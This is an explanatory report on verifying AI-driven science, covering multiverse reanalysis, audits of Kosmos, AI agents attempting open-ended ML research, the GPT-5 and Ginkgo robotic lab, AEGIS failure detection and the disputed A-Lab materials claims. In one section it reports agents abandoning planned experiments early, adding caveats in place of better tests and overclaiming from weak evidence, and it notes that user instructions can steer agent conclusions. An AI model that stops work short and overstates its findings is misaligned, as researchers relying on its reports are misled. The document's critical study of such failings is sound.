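Every analysis involves choices that a competent person could have made differently. For the ABCA1 data, suppose there are three reasonable ways to adjust for the total RNA in each sample, two rules for discarding genes with very low counts, two statistical models, and one odd-looking sample to keep or drop, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. If ABCA1 rises by at least half in all 24, the result does not depend on any of these choices. If the rise disappears whenever the odd sample is dropped, the claim depends on that sample. Agreement in 20 of the 24 would not mean that the claim has an 83% chance of being true, because all 24 use the same data and an analyst can raise the count by adding variants of a favourable choice.

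Researchers call this a multiverse analysis, and it used to require many analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a study in which 73 teams examined the same question about immigration policy and arrived at very different estimates. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents instead to reanalyze ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates with hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. The agents reproduced all the original estimates. Some conclusions held in every valid analysis, while others depended on single choices that the published papers never discussed.

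But agreement among agents can be misleading. In a pilot for the same work, 150 agents disagreed over the same kinds of choices as human analysts do, but within a narrower range. Users can also push agents towards an answer. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which the conclusions shifted with the model and with the persona the agent was given, even among methodologically sound analyses. An AI reviewer that checks only whether each method is defensible would not catch this. It is safer to fix the list of analyses in advance, use several models with neutral instructions, and report everything.

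Most of this evidence comes from social science, but analysts can also make different choices with laboratory data. Robin's agent and the human analysts estimated very different effects for ripasudil from the same cell measurements.

### New data and the audit of Kosmos

Testing a claim on data that another group collected is the strongest check that can be done on a computer, since it can expose a fluke or a fault in the original dataset. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tested AI agents on social and behavioural claims, including some that people had tried and failed to replicate. The agents could design and run the analysis well enough but had trouble finding suitable new data.

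Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. From mouse data, Kosmos proposed that certain ageing neurons lose flippases, proteins that keep one type of lipid on the inner side of the cell membrane, and that immune cells then clear the neurons away. The researchers themselves checked another group's dataset and saw the same pattern, though weaker. They also had an agent repeat the analysis several times, which can guard against an error in one run but not a problem in the data.

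The developers also asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
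| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The developers chose the three reports, and with only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, one would expect interpretations to be less accurate than calculations. An expert can recompute a number, but an interpretation is a judgment about what the number means, and Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. Interpretations are also what a laboratory would usually be asked to test. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at 79% accuracy roughly five of them would be wrong.

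### Why working code is not enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at whole studies instead of single statements. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

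The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to regenerate their results. The logs contained no significant attempt to misrepresent findings. Both papers would therefore probably have passed a rerun. The researchers still rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers' main complaint was that the evidence did not address the question. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and tested it on only a few hand-picked traits. The other agent tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data, dropped them all within 14 hours after small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer of that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections beforehand, but the agents added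 caveats when they needed to run better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and some of the researchers were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a second run on the detector question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, failed in much the same way.

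### When a claim should go to the bench

A result from flawed data can still reproduce perfectly. If someone had swapped the labels on the treated and untreated tubes, all 24 analyses of ABCA1 would agree on the wrong direction, and so would a hundred agents. Some flaws leave no trace in the files, but others do. For example, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) mentions a correction that removed one "discovery" from a well-known automated materials study because the compound had been in the training data.

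Accurate data can also fail to answer the question. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and matched the original researchers' figures almost exactly. It then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of RNA and DNA rather than making new ones. The dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, so no reanalysis could settle the point.

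The rule, then, is that a claim should go to the bench once its result has survived reanalysis and the remaining doubt is one that only new samples can resolve. For a claim with data behind it, surviving means that:

- the original code, run on the raw data with old outputs deleted, gives the reported numbers;
- several agents that have not seen the results rebuild the analysis and get the same direction, with an effect above the threshold set in advance;
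- the direction and threshold hold across a list of analyses fixed beforehand.

If an attempt to rebuild an analysis fails, the next step should be to find where the two versions differ, because the description may have left that step out. Missing data leaves a claim unchecked but does not refute it. If the result depends on a single choice that the data cannot settle, such as which readings count as living cells, the claim can still go forward, provided the new experiment is designed to settle that choice. A hypothesis with no data behind it skips these steps and is considered for bench time on its other merits. Reanalysis costs tens of dollars a time and bench work costs far more, so reanalysis is worth doing even if it stops only a few claims. The ABCA1 claim should go to the bench if the rise with Y-27632 holds up, since reanalysis cannot show what ripasudil does.

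## Running the experiment by robot and knowing that it ran correctly

New samples can test a claim only if the laboratory followed the protocol. A robot can finish every command without an error message and still fail to add the drug to a well, so laboratories have to check the run before they interpret the data.

### One automated run from design to data

A well-documented example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's machines ran them. OpenAI announced the results on 5 February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, and Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

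The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which doesn't use living cells. Researchers break open bacteria and keep the contents, called the lysate, which include the machinery that makes proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and an energy source. Here the protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, which glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has made.

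GPT-5 was looking for a cheap recipe rather than testing a hypothesis, but an ABCA1 experiment would go through much the same stages.

1. GPT-5 wrote a design for one plate, with the volume of each reagent in each mixture.
2. A program compared the design with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of what a valid design contains, and rejected it if it did not fit.
3. Software turned the design into instructions for the machines, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.
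4. Dispensers filled each well with 20 microlitres: 2 of a basic buffer, 11 for the reagents that GPT-5 could vary, 2 of DNA and 5 of lysate.
5. A plate reader measured the fluorescence before the reaction, to confirm that the reference samples were in place and that the lysate had gone in.
6. The sealed plate stayed at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
7. A dispenser diluted the wells, a second plate reader measured them, and software converted the readings into grams of protein per litre.
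8. The results went back to GPT-5 as a file. It wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

Each plate had 384 wells, in 24 columns of 16. The first three columns held purified protein at 15 known concentrations, with three wells for each, which gave the curve for converting fluorescence into grams. GPT-5's 78 mixtures, each repeated in four wells, filled 312 of the other 336 wells, and the remaining 24 held positive and negative controls.

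The schema checked the layout of the plate, the number of replicates of each mixture, and whether each reagent was in stock and its volume within the permitted range. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as were needed. Even so, at least two faulty designs out of 480 got through. In one, GPT-5 had changed the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells received more than 20 microlitres. In the other, it had divided by a million when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose. The team found both mistakes only after the plates had run. The team might have mistaken a subtler error, such as half the intended dose of one reagent, for a poor recipe.

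Incubation also varied. When the cloud laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. When the usual incubator was unavailable, some sets were shaken in a different one for six hours. In the first three of the six rounds, GPT-5 received only the amounts of protein, so it could not allow for these differences. From the fourth round, it also received the actual incubation times, reagent lot numbers, readings from the controls and records of dispensing errors.

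### Noise, and what people changed

The early data were very noisy. Replicates on the same plate had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) above 40%. GPT-5's notebook entries included criticism of this noise, and Ginkgo's staff worked out how to fix it. One dispenser, which moves liquid with pulses of sound, worked poorly with some of the concentrated stocks, so the staff diluted them. Other ingredients were coming out of solution, so the staff replaced one, a carbohydrate, with a shorter-chain version and made the tyrosine stock more alkaline. They tested the new stocks by hand.

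The median coefficient of variation per plate then fell to 17%, and 90% of the plates initially screened were below 30%. To see what the improvement was worth, suppose that two mixtures each have *n* replicates and the same coefficient of variation. The smallest difference that stands out from the noise is roughly

1.96 × *CV* × √(2/*n*)

as a share of the mean. With four replicates, that is about 55% at the original noise level and 24% at the later one. Before the changes, GPT-5 could have missed a recipe that was half as good again as its neighbour. In the ABCA1 experiment, where the threshold is a 1.5-fold rise, noise of 40% would make four wells per group nearly useless.

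### The result and the two sets of totals

The best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the earlier benchmark, as calling it "a pretty big deal".

The $422 comes from tests done by hand. Smith and colleagues chose promising recipes from the robots' plates and retested them in 2-millilitre tubes, where the best one made 3.04 grams per litre. The same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Retesting was sensible because the best of thousands of noisy readings is likely to be inflated. The $698 is another group's published cost of $1,676 per litre divided by its published yield of 2.4 grams per litre. Smith and colleagues used the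 same ingredient prices as that group, but a difference in lysate quality could still account for part of the saving.

The result covers a single protein. When the team tried one of its recipes on 12 others, six were plentiful enough to see on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a second assay detected nine. People also improved the DNA and the lysate partway through, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the model.

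Published accounts give different totals for how much was tested. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures over the six rounds, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. Elsewhere, they give over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI uses the larger totals, and calls the 36,000 "compositions" in one place and "reactions" in another. The 36,000 must refer to mixtures rather than single wells, because four replicates of each would produce 144,000 readings, close to the "almost 150,000" that Smith and colleagues report. The larger total may include test plates from outside the six rounds. A hundred extra plates could hold up to 7,800 mixtures, enough to cover the gap of about 6,500, but neither Smith and colleagues nor OpenAI explain the difference.

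### Failures that leave no error message

In *AEGIS* (2026), Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues describe silent failures, in which a run goes wrong but the robot reports nothing unusual. In a self-driving laboratory, the bad data then influence which experiment the software chooses next. *AEGIS* divides these failures into mistakes in the protocol and physical faults during the run.

A mistake in the protocol or a physical fault could ruin the ABCA1 experiment. If the protocol told the robot to use the same pipette tip for Y-27632 and then for the solvent-only wells, the code would run without errors, but the wells that should contain no drug would contain traces of it. ABCA1 might rise in them too, and the ratio *R* of treated to untreated cells would shrink. A physical fault, such as a missing tip, could also make the claim look false. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories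 for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, gradual drift and sample mix-ups among the problems that laboratories run by AI agents will face.

### Checking the protocol against the assay

A schema can confirm that a volume is within range, but it usually doesn't include the reason a control well must stay free of the drug. The AEGIS system adds that kind of knowledge for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot. Its developers wrote 22 rules for common assays, such as using a fresh tip before touching a control that should contain no DNA. A language model checks the robot's code against the rules and lists any violations.

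Setty and colleagues tested this on 24 protocols: 13 in which they had planted a mistake and 11 that they took to be correct. Two of the 11, both from the manufacturer's own tutorials, turned out to reuse tips when they should not, so there were really 15 faulty protocols and nine sound ones. All five language models found every planted mistake. The best three also flagged one sound protocol. Their score on a common measure, *F*₁, was

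*F*₁ = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) = 30/31 ≈ 0.97

where *TP* is the number of faults found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of faults missed.

Both the rules and the language model contributed. Without the rules, GPT-4o flagged ten of the 11 protocols that were supposed to be correct, which would make its warnings easy to ignore. A simple program that searched the code for patterns, with no language model, missed five faults. But every planted fault broke a rule already on the list, so the test gives little evidence about faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for. A laboratory measuring ABCA1 would have to add its own rules, for instance that no ripasudil may enter the solvent-only wells.

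### Watching the robot

Some pipetting robots, which cost $100,000 to $300,000, measure the air pressure inside the tip. Setty and colleagues describe how Hamilton's machines record the pressure throughout each transfer and compare it with the curve expected for that liquid. This should reveal a blocked tip or an air bubble even when the liquid is clear. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor, so AEGIS uses a webcam.

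The camera takes four images of each transfer: as the tip fills, as it moves, as it empties, and afterwards. A statistical model trained only on normal transfers reconstructs the images, and a larger error indicates a more unusual transfer. In tests with recorded images, the model detected 23 of 36 deliberate failures. It detected five of the six wells that received no liquid, but only one of the six transfers with an air bubble.

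It also raised false alarms on six of ten normal wells. That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most transfers succeed. If one well in 100 failed, 1,000 wells would include ten failures and 990 good transfers. At the rates in the test, the model would flag about six of the failures and nearly 600 of the good wells. Ten normal wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, but even a rate of 25% would produce about 250 false alarms, far more than the number of real failures. To deal with this, AEGIS uses a second model, which can interpret images, to check the flagged transfers and decide whether to stop the robot.

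Setty and colleagues then tested the whole system on a working robot, with five runs for each type of failure.

| Planted failure | Caught when only flagged wells get a second look | Caught when every well gets one |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |
| Too little liquid dispensed, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little liquid dispensed, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
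| Tip never filled, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Too little liquid dispensed, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The result for water matters most for biology because many drug solutions and buffers are just as clear. A webcam of this kind could confirm that the robot had picked up a tip for the ripasudil, but probably not that the tip had dispensed the right amount. The system took about 13 seconds to halt the robot after detecting a failure. That was soon enough to protect the next well in these tests because the protocol discarded the tip after each well.

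### Controls and replicates on every plate

A positive control such as Y-27632 can show that an experiment failed, even if no one knows whether the cells, the drug, the timing or the assay caused the failure. The controls on Ginkgo's plates served the same purpose, and the reading before incubation could show a missing dispense 20 hours before the final result.

A control detects faults that affect the whole plate, but replicates are more useful for detecting a fault in a single well. If four wells should all read 10 and one receives no DNA, the readings are 10, 10, 10 and 0. The mean falls to 7.5 and the coefficient of variation rises to 67%, which makes the fault obvious.

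Replicates can also match closely and all be wrong. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dispenser can have low variation and still deliver the wrong volume. If it delivers 8 microlitres every time instead of 10, the replicates will match almost perfectly. A bad stock solution would have the same effect, since all four replicates use it. To detect such errors, the laboratory needs a sample whose true value it knows, such as the purified protein in Ginkgo's first three columns. Even those samples would not have revealed a bad stock of magnesium, because it went only into GPT-5's mixtures.

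The most direct test of a robot is to have a person repeat its work on the same samples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for their system, AutoDNA, in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, using an assay that detects particular DNA sequences. The robot and the person processed eight samples each. Their readings were statistically equivalent, and the same samples came out positive. A comparison this small can rule out a large difference between the robot and the person, but it can't rule out occasional failures.

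### Standard commands and records

Instruments from different manufacturers take different commands, so it is difficult for one program to run them all and record what they did. SiLA 2, an industry standard, addresses the difficulty of running them by giving each instrument a machine-readable description of the commands it accepts and the properties it can report, such as temperature. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an alternative in which AI agents read the status of instruments and operate them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

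AutoDNA turns each instrument's manual into a set of simple operations described in ordinary language. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, the two operations are setting the temperature and starting. The language model wrote code that ran when it had these descriptions, but only an outline with no real commands when Wu and colleagues removed them. With the descriptions, it also detected that its first version of the code had left out a transfer, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

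A common set of commands lets a laboratory swap one instrument for another. When the heater was busy, AutoDNA rewrote a protocol to use a thermal cycler instead. This saves time, but Zhang and colleagues caution that two instruments with the same commands may differ in calibration, delay and physical limits. Anyone interpreting the data therefore needs to know about the swap.

Zhang and colleagues propose an audit record for every action. It would include the exact command, the instrument and its calibration, the time, the software version, any human intervention and the event that triggered the action. It would also mark whether a command was *accepted* (joined an instrument's queue), *completed* (met the instrument's condition for finishing) or *failed*. The difference between accepted and completed matters for ABCA1. If an incubator accepts a one-hour treatment but starts it 40 minutes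 late, a log of accepted commands will show the wrong exposure to the drug.

Zhang and colleagues have built software that stores commands and device events, but they have not yet tested the full system on laboratory hardware. No one has therefore measured how often such records catch faults. The records would be more useful for tracing a fault than for noticing it, because a transfer can be recorded as complete even if no liquid left the pipette tip.

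### AutoDNA and AutoLabs

At Ginkgo, GPT-5 only chose recipes, and people wrote the protocols that the machines followed. In AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, language models do more of the work of turning an idea into instructions for a robot.

AutoDNA's most demanding test was to store a sentence in DNA and read it back. Agents worked out how to encode the sentence, then had the machines make 78 short strands of DNA, store them and read their sequences. In the 2025 preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, and that this version used 11,382 operations on more than 20 types of equipment. In both versions, the system recovered the sentence without error.

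Small risks of failure add up over a long protocol. If each of 9,365 steps independently succeeded 99.99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 39%. DNA storage can tolerate some errors because each strand exists in many copies, so the sequence can be recovered even though about one copy in six was incomplete or wrong. The result is also easy to check, because the correct sentence is already known. An experiment on ABCA1 has no known answer to compare with, so a long run would need controls at several points.

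AutoLabs turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that prepares and processes chemical samples. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested it on five experiments, from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed reaction on several plates. The best versions produced procedures close to those experts had written, with an *F*₁ above 0.89 on the hardest tasks. Using a reasoning model cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex experiments. Language models check the steps against written instructions, as the system has no formal schema. Ordinary code converts the steps into a file for the robot, and a person reviews the steps before the run.

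PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) states that AutoLabs successfully translated every experiment. However, the robot fully executed only two of the five, according to the trade publication R&D World, and files for the most complex one sometimes had trouble loading. Expert review improved the instructions, but the expert missed at least one mistake, an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When users without expertise answered the system's questions, the instructions were less accurate than when they let the system decide. A person's approval of a protocol is therefore weak evidence that it is correct unless that person knows both the robot and the experiment.

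None of the three systems removed people from the laboratory.

| System | What people still did |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Wrote the machine protocols; made the DNA, lysate and reference protein; prepared and corrected the stocks; bought new reagents; loaded and unloaded the machines; monitored them remotely; ran the tube experiments by hand |
| AutoDNA | Stated the goal; restocked reagents and consumables; maintained the instruments |
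| AutoLabs | Described the experiment; answered questions about it; chose hardware options such as tip size; reviewed the steps before the robot ran them |

Smith and colleagues name eight people who loaded and unloaded materials and carried out the manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Any of these tasks could introduce an error that doesn't appear in the robot's log, such as putting the wrong bottle in the right position.

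### A checklist for accepting a run

The tests above suggest that no single check is enough. A laboratory could accept the ABCA1 plate run as valid if it confirms the following points.

- **Design:** The final code passes the schema, including checks on units and on the total volume in each well.
- **Assay rules:** Someone who knows the assay, or a tool such as AEGIS, has found no route by which a drug could reach the solvent-only wells.
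- **Materials:** The lot numbers and positions of the cells, drugs and reagents match the plan, and a second person has checked anything loaded by hand.
- **Execution:** Every command reached the completed state, the exposure to ripasudil lasted the planned hour within a stated tolerance, and the record lists every swap of instrument and human intervention.
- **Liquid transfer:** Pressure readings show no unexplained fault. If the robot has no pressure sensor, a test with dye or a balance on the same day shows that it delivers the right volume.
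- **Controls:** Y-27632 raises ABCA1 by at least the amount set in advance, and wells without RNA give almost no signal.
- **Accuracy:** Samples with known amounts of ABCA1 RNA read close to their true values.
- **Noise:** The coefficient of variation among replicates is below a limit chosen for the size of effect the experiment is meant to detect.

As with the threshold for *R*, the laboratory should set these limits before the run. Whoever applies them should do so before seeing the ripasudil results, so that an unwelcome result does not prompt a harder search for faults. The laboratory should repeat any plate that fails, count the failed run neither for nor against the claim, and report how many plates it discarded. If it discards many, the assay probably needs more work before anyone relies on the plates that passed.

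## Deciding whether the measurement supports the claim

Even after a run passes these checks, someone has to decide what its readings mean. Laboratories increasingly leave this to software, because robots that work day and night produce more data than the staff can read. The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders, shows how this can go wrong.

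*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives 36 out of 57 and no longer calls the compounds new to science.

### How X-rays identify a powder

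The A-Lab's targets were crystals, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Calculations in the Materials Project, a public database, predicted that these crystals would be stable or nearly so. For each target, software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up half or less of the product, the software tried another recipe.

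The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays, and the reflections reinforce each other only at angles where

*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, *n* is a whole number and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument records a row of peaks as it sweeps through the angle 2*θ*. The positions of the peaks show the distances between layers, and their heights depend on the kinds of atoms and their arrangement. A mixture's pattern combines the peaks of all its ingredients, so the analyst has to work out which set of compounds would produce it.

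A small peak can determine whether a measurement supports the claim. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, is an oxide of magnesium and nickel whose atomic pattern should repeat every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The Materials Project predicted an ordered structure, in which magnesium and nickel have separate places, so neighbouring layers differ. With the usual copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms, sin *θ* = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183, so this structure should give a peak near 2*θ* = 21°. In a disordered structure, the two metals share the same places at random, so the layers are the same on average, their reflections cancel at that angle, and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's sample had no peak there, as expected if it was disordered.

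### How the software read the patterns

The A-Lab used two programs to interpret each pattern. The first was a neural network that Szymanski and colleagues trained separately for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds made from the same elements. They simulated 200 variations of each compound to imitate strained crystals, impurities and other imperfections. A hundred versions of the network then each identified what the sample contained, and the share that agreed served as the confidence in that identification.

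The second program carried out Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed set of crystals should produce, then adjusts quantities such as their proportions and layer spacings to bring it closer to the measured pattern. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

*R*wp = √[Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ²]

where *y*ᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, *c*ᵢ is the calculated intensity and *w*ᵢ gives more weight to more precise readings. An AI agent chose what to adjust at each step, and its training rewarded it for lowering *R*wp. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That was a narrow preparation for targets that spanned 33 elements and about 40 types of structure.

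A low *R*wp also cannot show that the proposed crystals are the right ones. A peak the model leaves out may raise the score no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do, yet it may mean the whole identification is wrong. When the automatic fit was poor, people stepped in, and if they suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern using a disordered version of the target.

### The critique

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the results on social media. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level". He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to examine the data in detail. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 compounds: the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab's staff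 obtained by treating samples further by hand.

They identified four types of problem in the 36 compounds that each made up more than half of their sample. Some compounds had several of these problems, and only one had none.

| Problem | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to rely on | 18 of 36 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where the model left several peaks unexplained |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 of 36 | Mg₃NiO₄, fitted as disordered |
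| There is no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 of 36 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 of 36 | MnAgO₂ |

The most common problem began with the predictions. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. If the elements mix at random in the real material, the database can list an ordered compound as new while the furnace produces a disordered one that chemists have known for decades.

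X-rays can distinguish ordered and disordered structures more easily in some compounds than in others. In Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, order would produce a strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern did not have one. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the deciding peak would be at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not show it. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the ordered atoms would be tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost equally because they have 50 and 51 electrons. Leeman and colleagues could explain that pattern with tin oxide and a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

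Other A-Lab samples looked like mixtures. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, "Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" accounts for all the obvious X-ray diffraction peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds. The paper argues that anyone claiming a new material must show that it explains the data better than known materials that could plausibly have formed. By that standard, it accepts that the A-Lab made three of its targets as predicted, but other groups had already reported all three. It concludes that the A-Lab discovered no new materials.

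This critique also had limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements by tracing published graphs, did not refit every pattern, and did not claim that their own fits were definitive. When X-ray data cannot distinguish a new compound from a known one, it is sensible to assume the known one until there is evidence for the new one, but this does not show that the new compound is absent.

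### The reply and the correction

Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he presented additional data that he argued confirmed the lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". VentureBeat reported that the new evidence showed the compounds had the right ingredients. This is useful but cannot settle whether the lab made the compounds, because a blend of unreacted starting powders can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the target.

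In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 successes. For each pattern, they checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks and, if one could, compared the fits. Reviewers then assessed the new analysis.

| Stage | Reported successes | Targets |
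|---|---|---|
| Original publication | 41 | 58 |
| After removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake | 40 | 57 |
| After excluding four compounds that X-rays alone could not confirm | 36 | 57 |

The success rate therefore fell from 71% to 63%. These 36 compounds are not the same 36 as in the critique, which included the two finished by hand and left out seven that made up less than half of their samples. A one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

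The correction also states that "new" was supposed to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. That is hard to reconcile with the original text, which claimed that, to the researchers' knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version drops this claim and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

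The correction establishes that the experiment is not evidence of 41 new materials. It also suggests that a target compound can be present even when the fit is poor. Of the 18 compounds whose fits Leeman and colleagues found too poor to rely on, 17 were among the original 41. The correction reclassified only four compounds as inconclusive and removed one, which was not among the 18, so the manual analysis must have upheld at least 13 of those 17. The software's fits were often poor evidence for a conclusion that Szymanski and colleagues still defend.

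What remains in dispute is how many of the 36 should count as successes. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered version or a partially disordered one. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, shows what this means in practice. Its atomic pattern repeats every 4.203 ångströms, between 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. If the spacing changes steadily with composition, the share of nickel among the metal atoms is

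(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

which is close to the quarter that the formula requires. Szymanski and colleagues can therefore say that they made the intended composition. Leeman and colleagues can say that the powder belongs to a family of mixed oxides that chemists have studied for years. They object to treating the two versions as the same material because order can change magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

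For other compounds, the two groups disagree about what is in the powder. The correction reanalysed the original X-ray data, so it could not add information missing from those data. Neutron diffraction can help because it distinguishes some elements that are nearly indistinguishable with X-rays, and electron microscopy can show which elements occur together in individual grains. Until someone makes such measurements, the number of targets a reader accepts that the A-Lab produced will depend partly on how much evidence that reader requires.

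Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the work, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems better suited to molecular compounds, where a change in composition alters the crystal structure in an obvious way. She thought a knowledgeable person would still have to interpret the patterns until software could handle atoms that mix or swap places. In 2026, the A-Lab was installing a furnace that can follow reactions as they happen, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Before that, its researchers could identify only the starting materials and the final products.

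### When the assay produces the effect

Biological assays can mislead in a similar way when they produce artefacts, which are changes in the reading caused by the measuring method rather than by the effect under study. One well-documented case involves PTC124, later called ataluren, a drug for genetic diseases in which a misplaced stop signal makes cells produce a shortened protein. Its developers were looking for compounds that help cells read past the signal.

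Researchers tested compounds, including PTC124, on cells carrying a luciferase gene with a misplaced stop signal. Luciferase is the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, so more light was supposed to mean that the cells were reading past the signal and making more of the complete enzyme. PTC124 increased the light. In 2009, however, Douglas Auld and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health showed that PTC124 binds to firefly luciferase. They argued that this protects the enzyme from breaking down, so it builds up and the cells glow more even if they don't read past the stop signal more often. The effect disappeared when they used luciferase from a sea pansy instead.

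The original assay therefore could not show that ataluren helps cells read past a stop signal. The drug might still have this effect, and researchers went on to argue about whether it does. Technical replicates would not have revealed the problem with the assay, because the drug binds to the enzyme in every well. Researchers can find such an artefact by measuring the same effect with a different method.

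The ABCA1 experiment could have an artefact of its own. Laboratories often measure a gene's RNA relative to a reference gene that they expect to stay constant, so the ratio for treated and untreated cells becomes

*R* = (ABCA1 ÷ reference, treated) / (ABCA1 ÷ reference, untreated)

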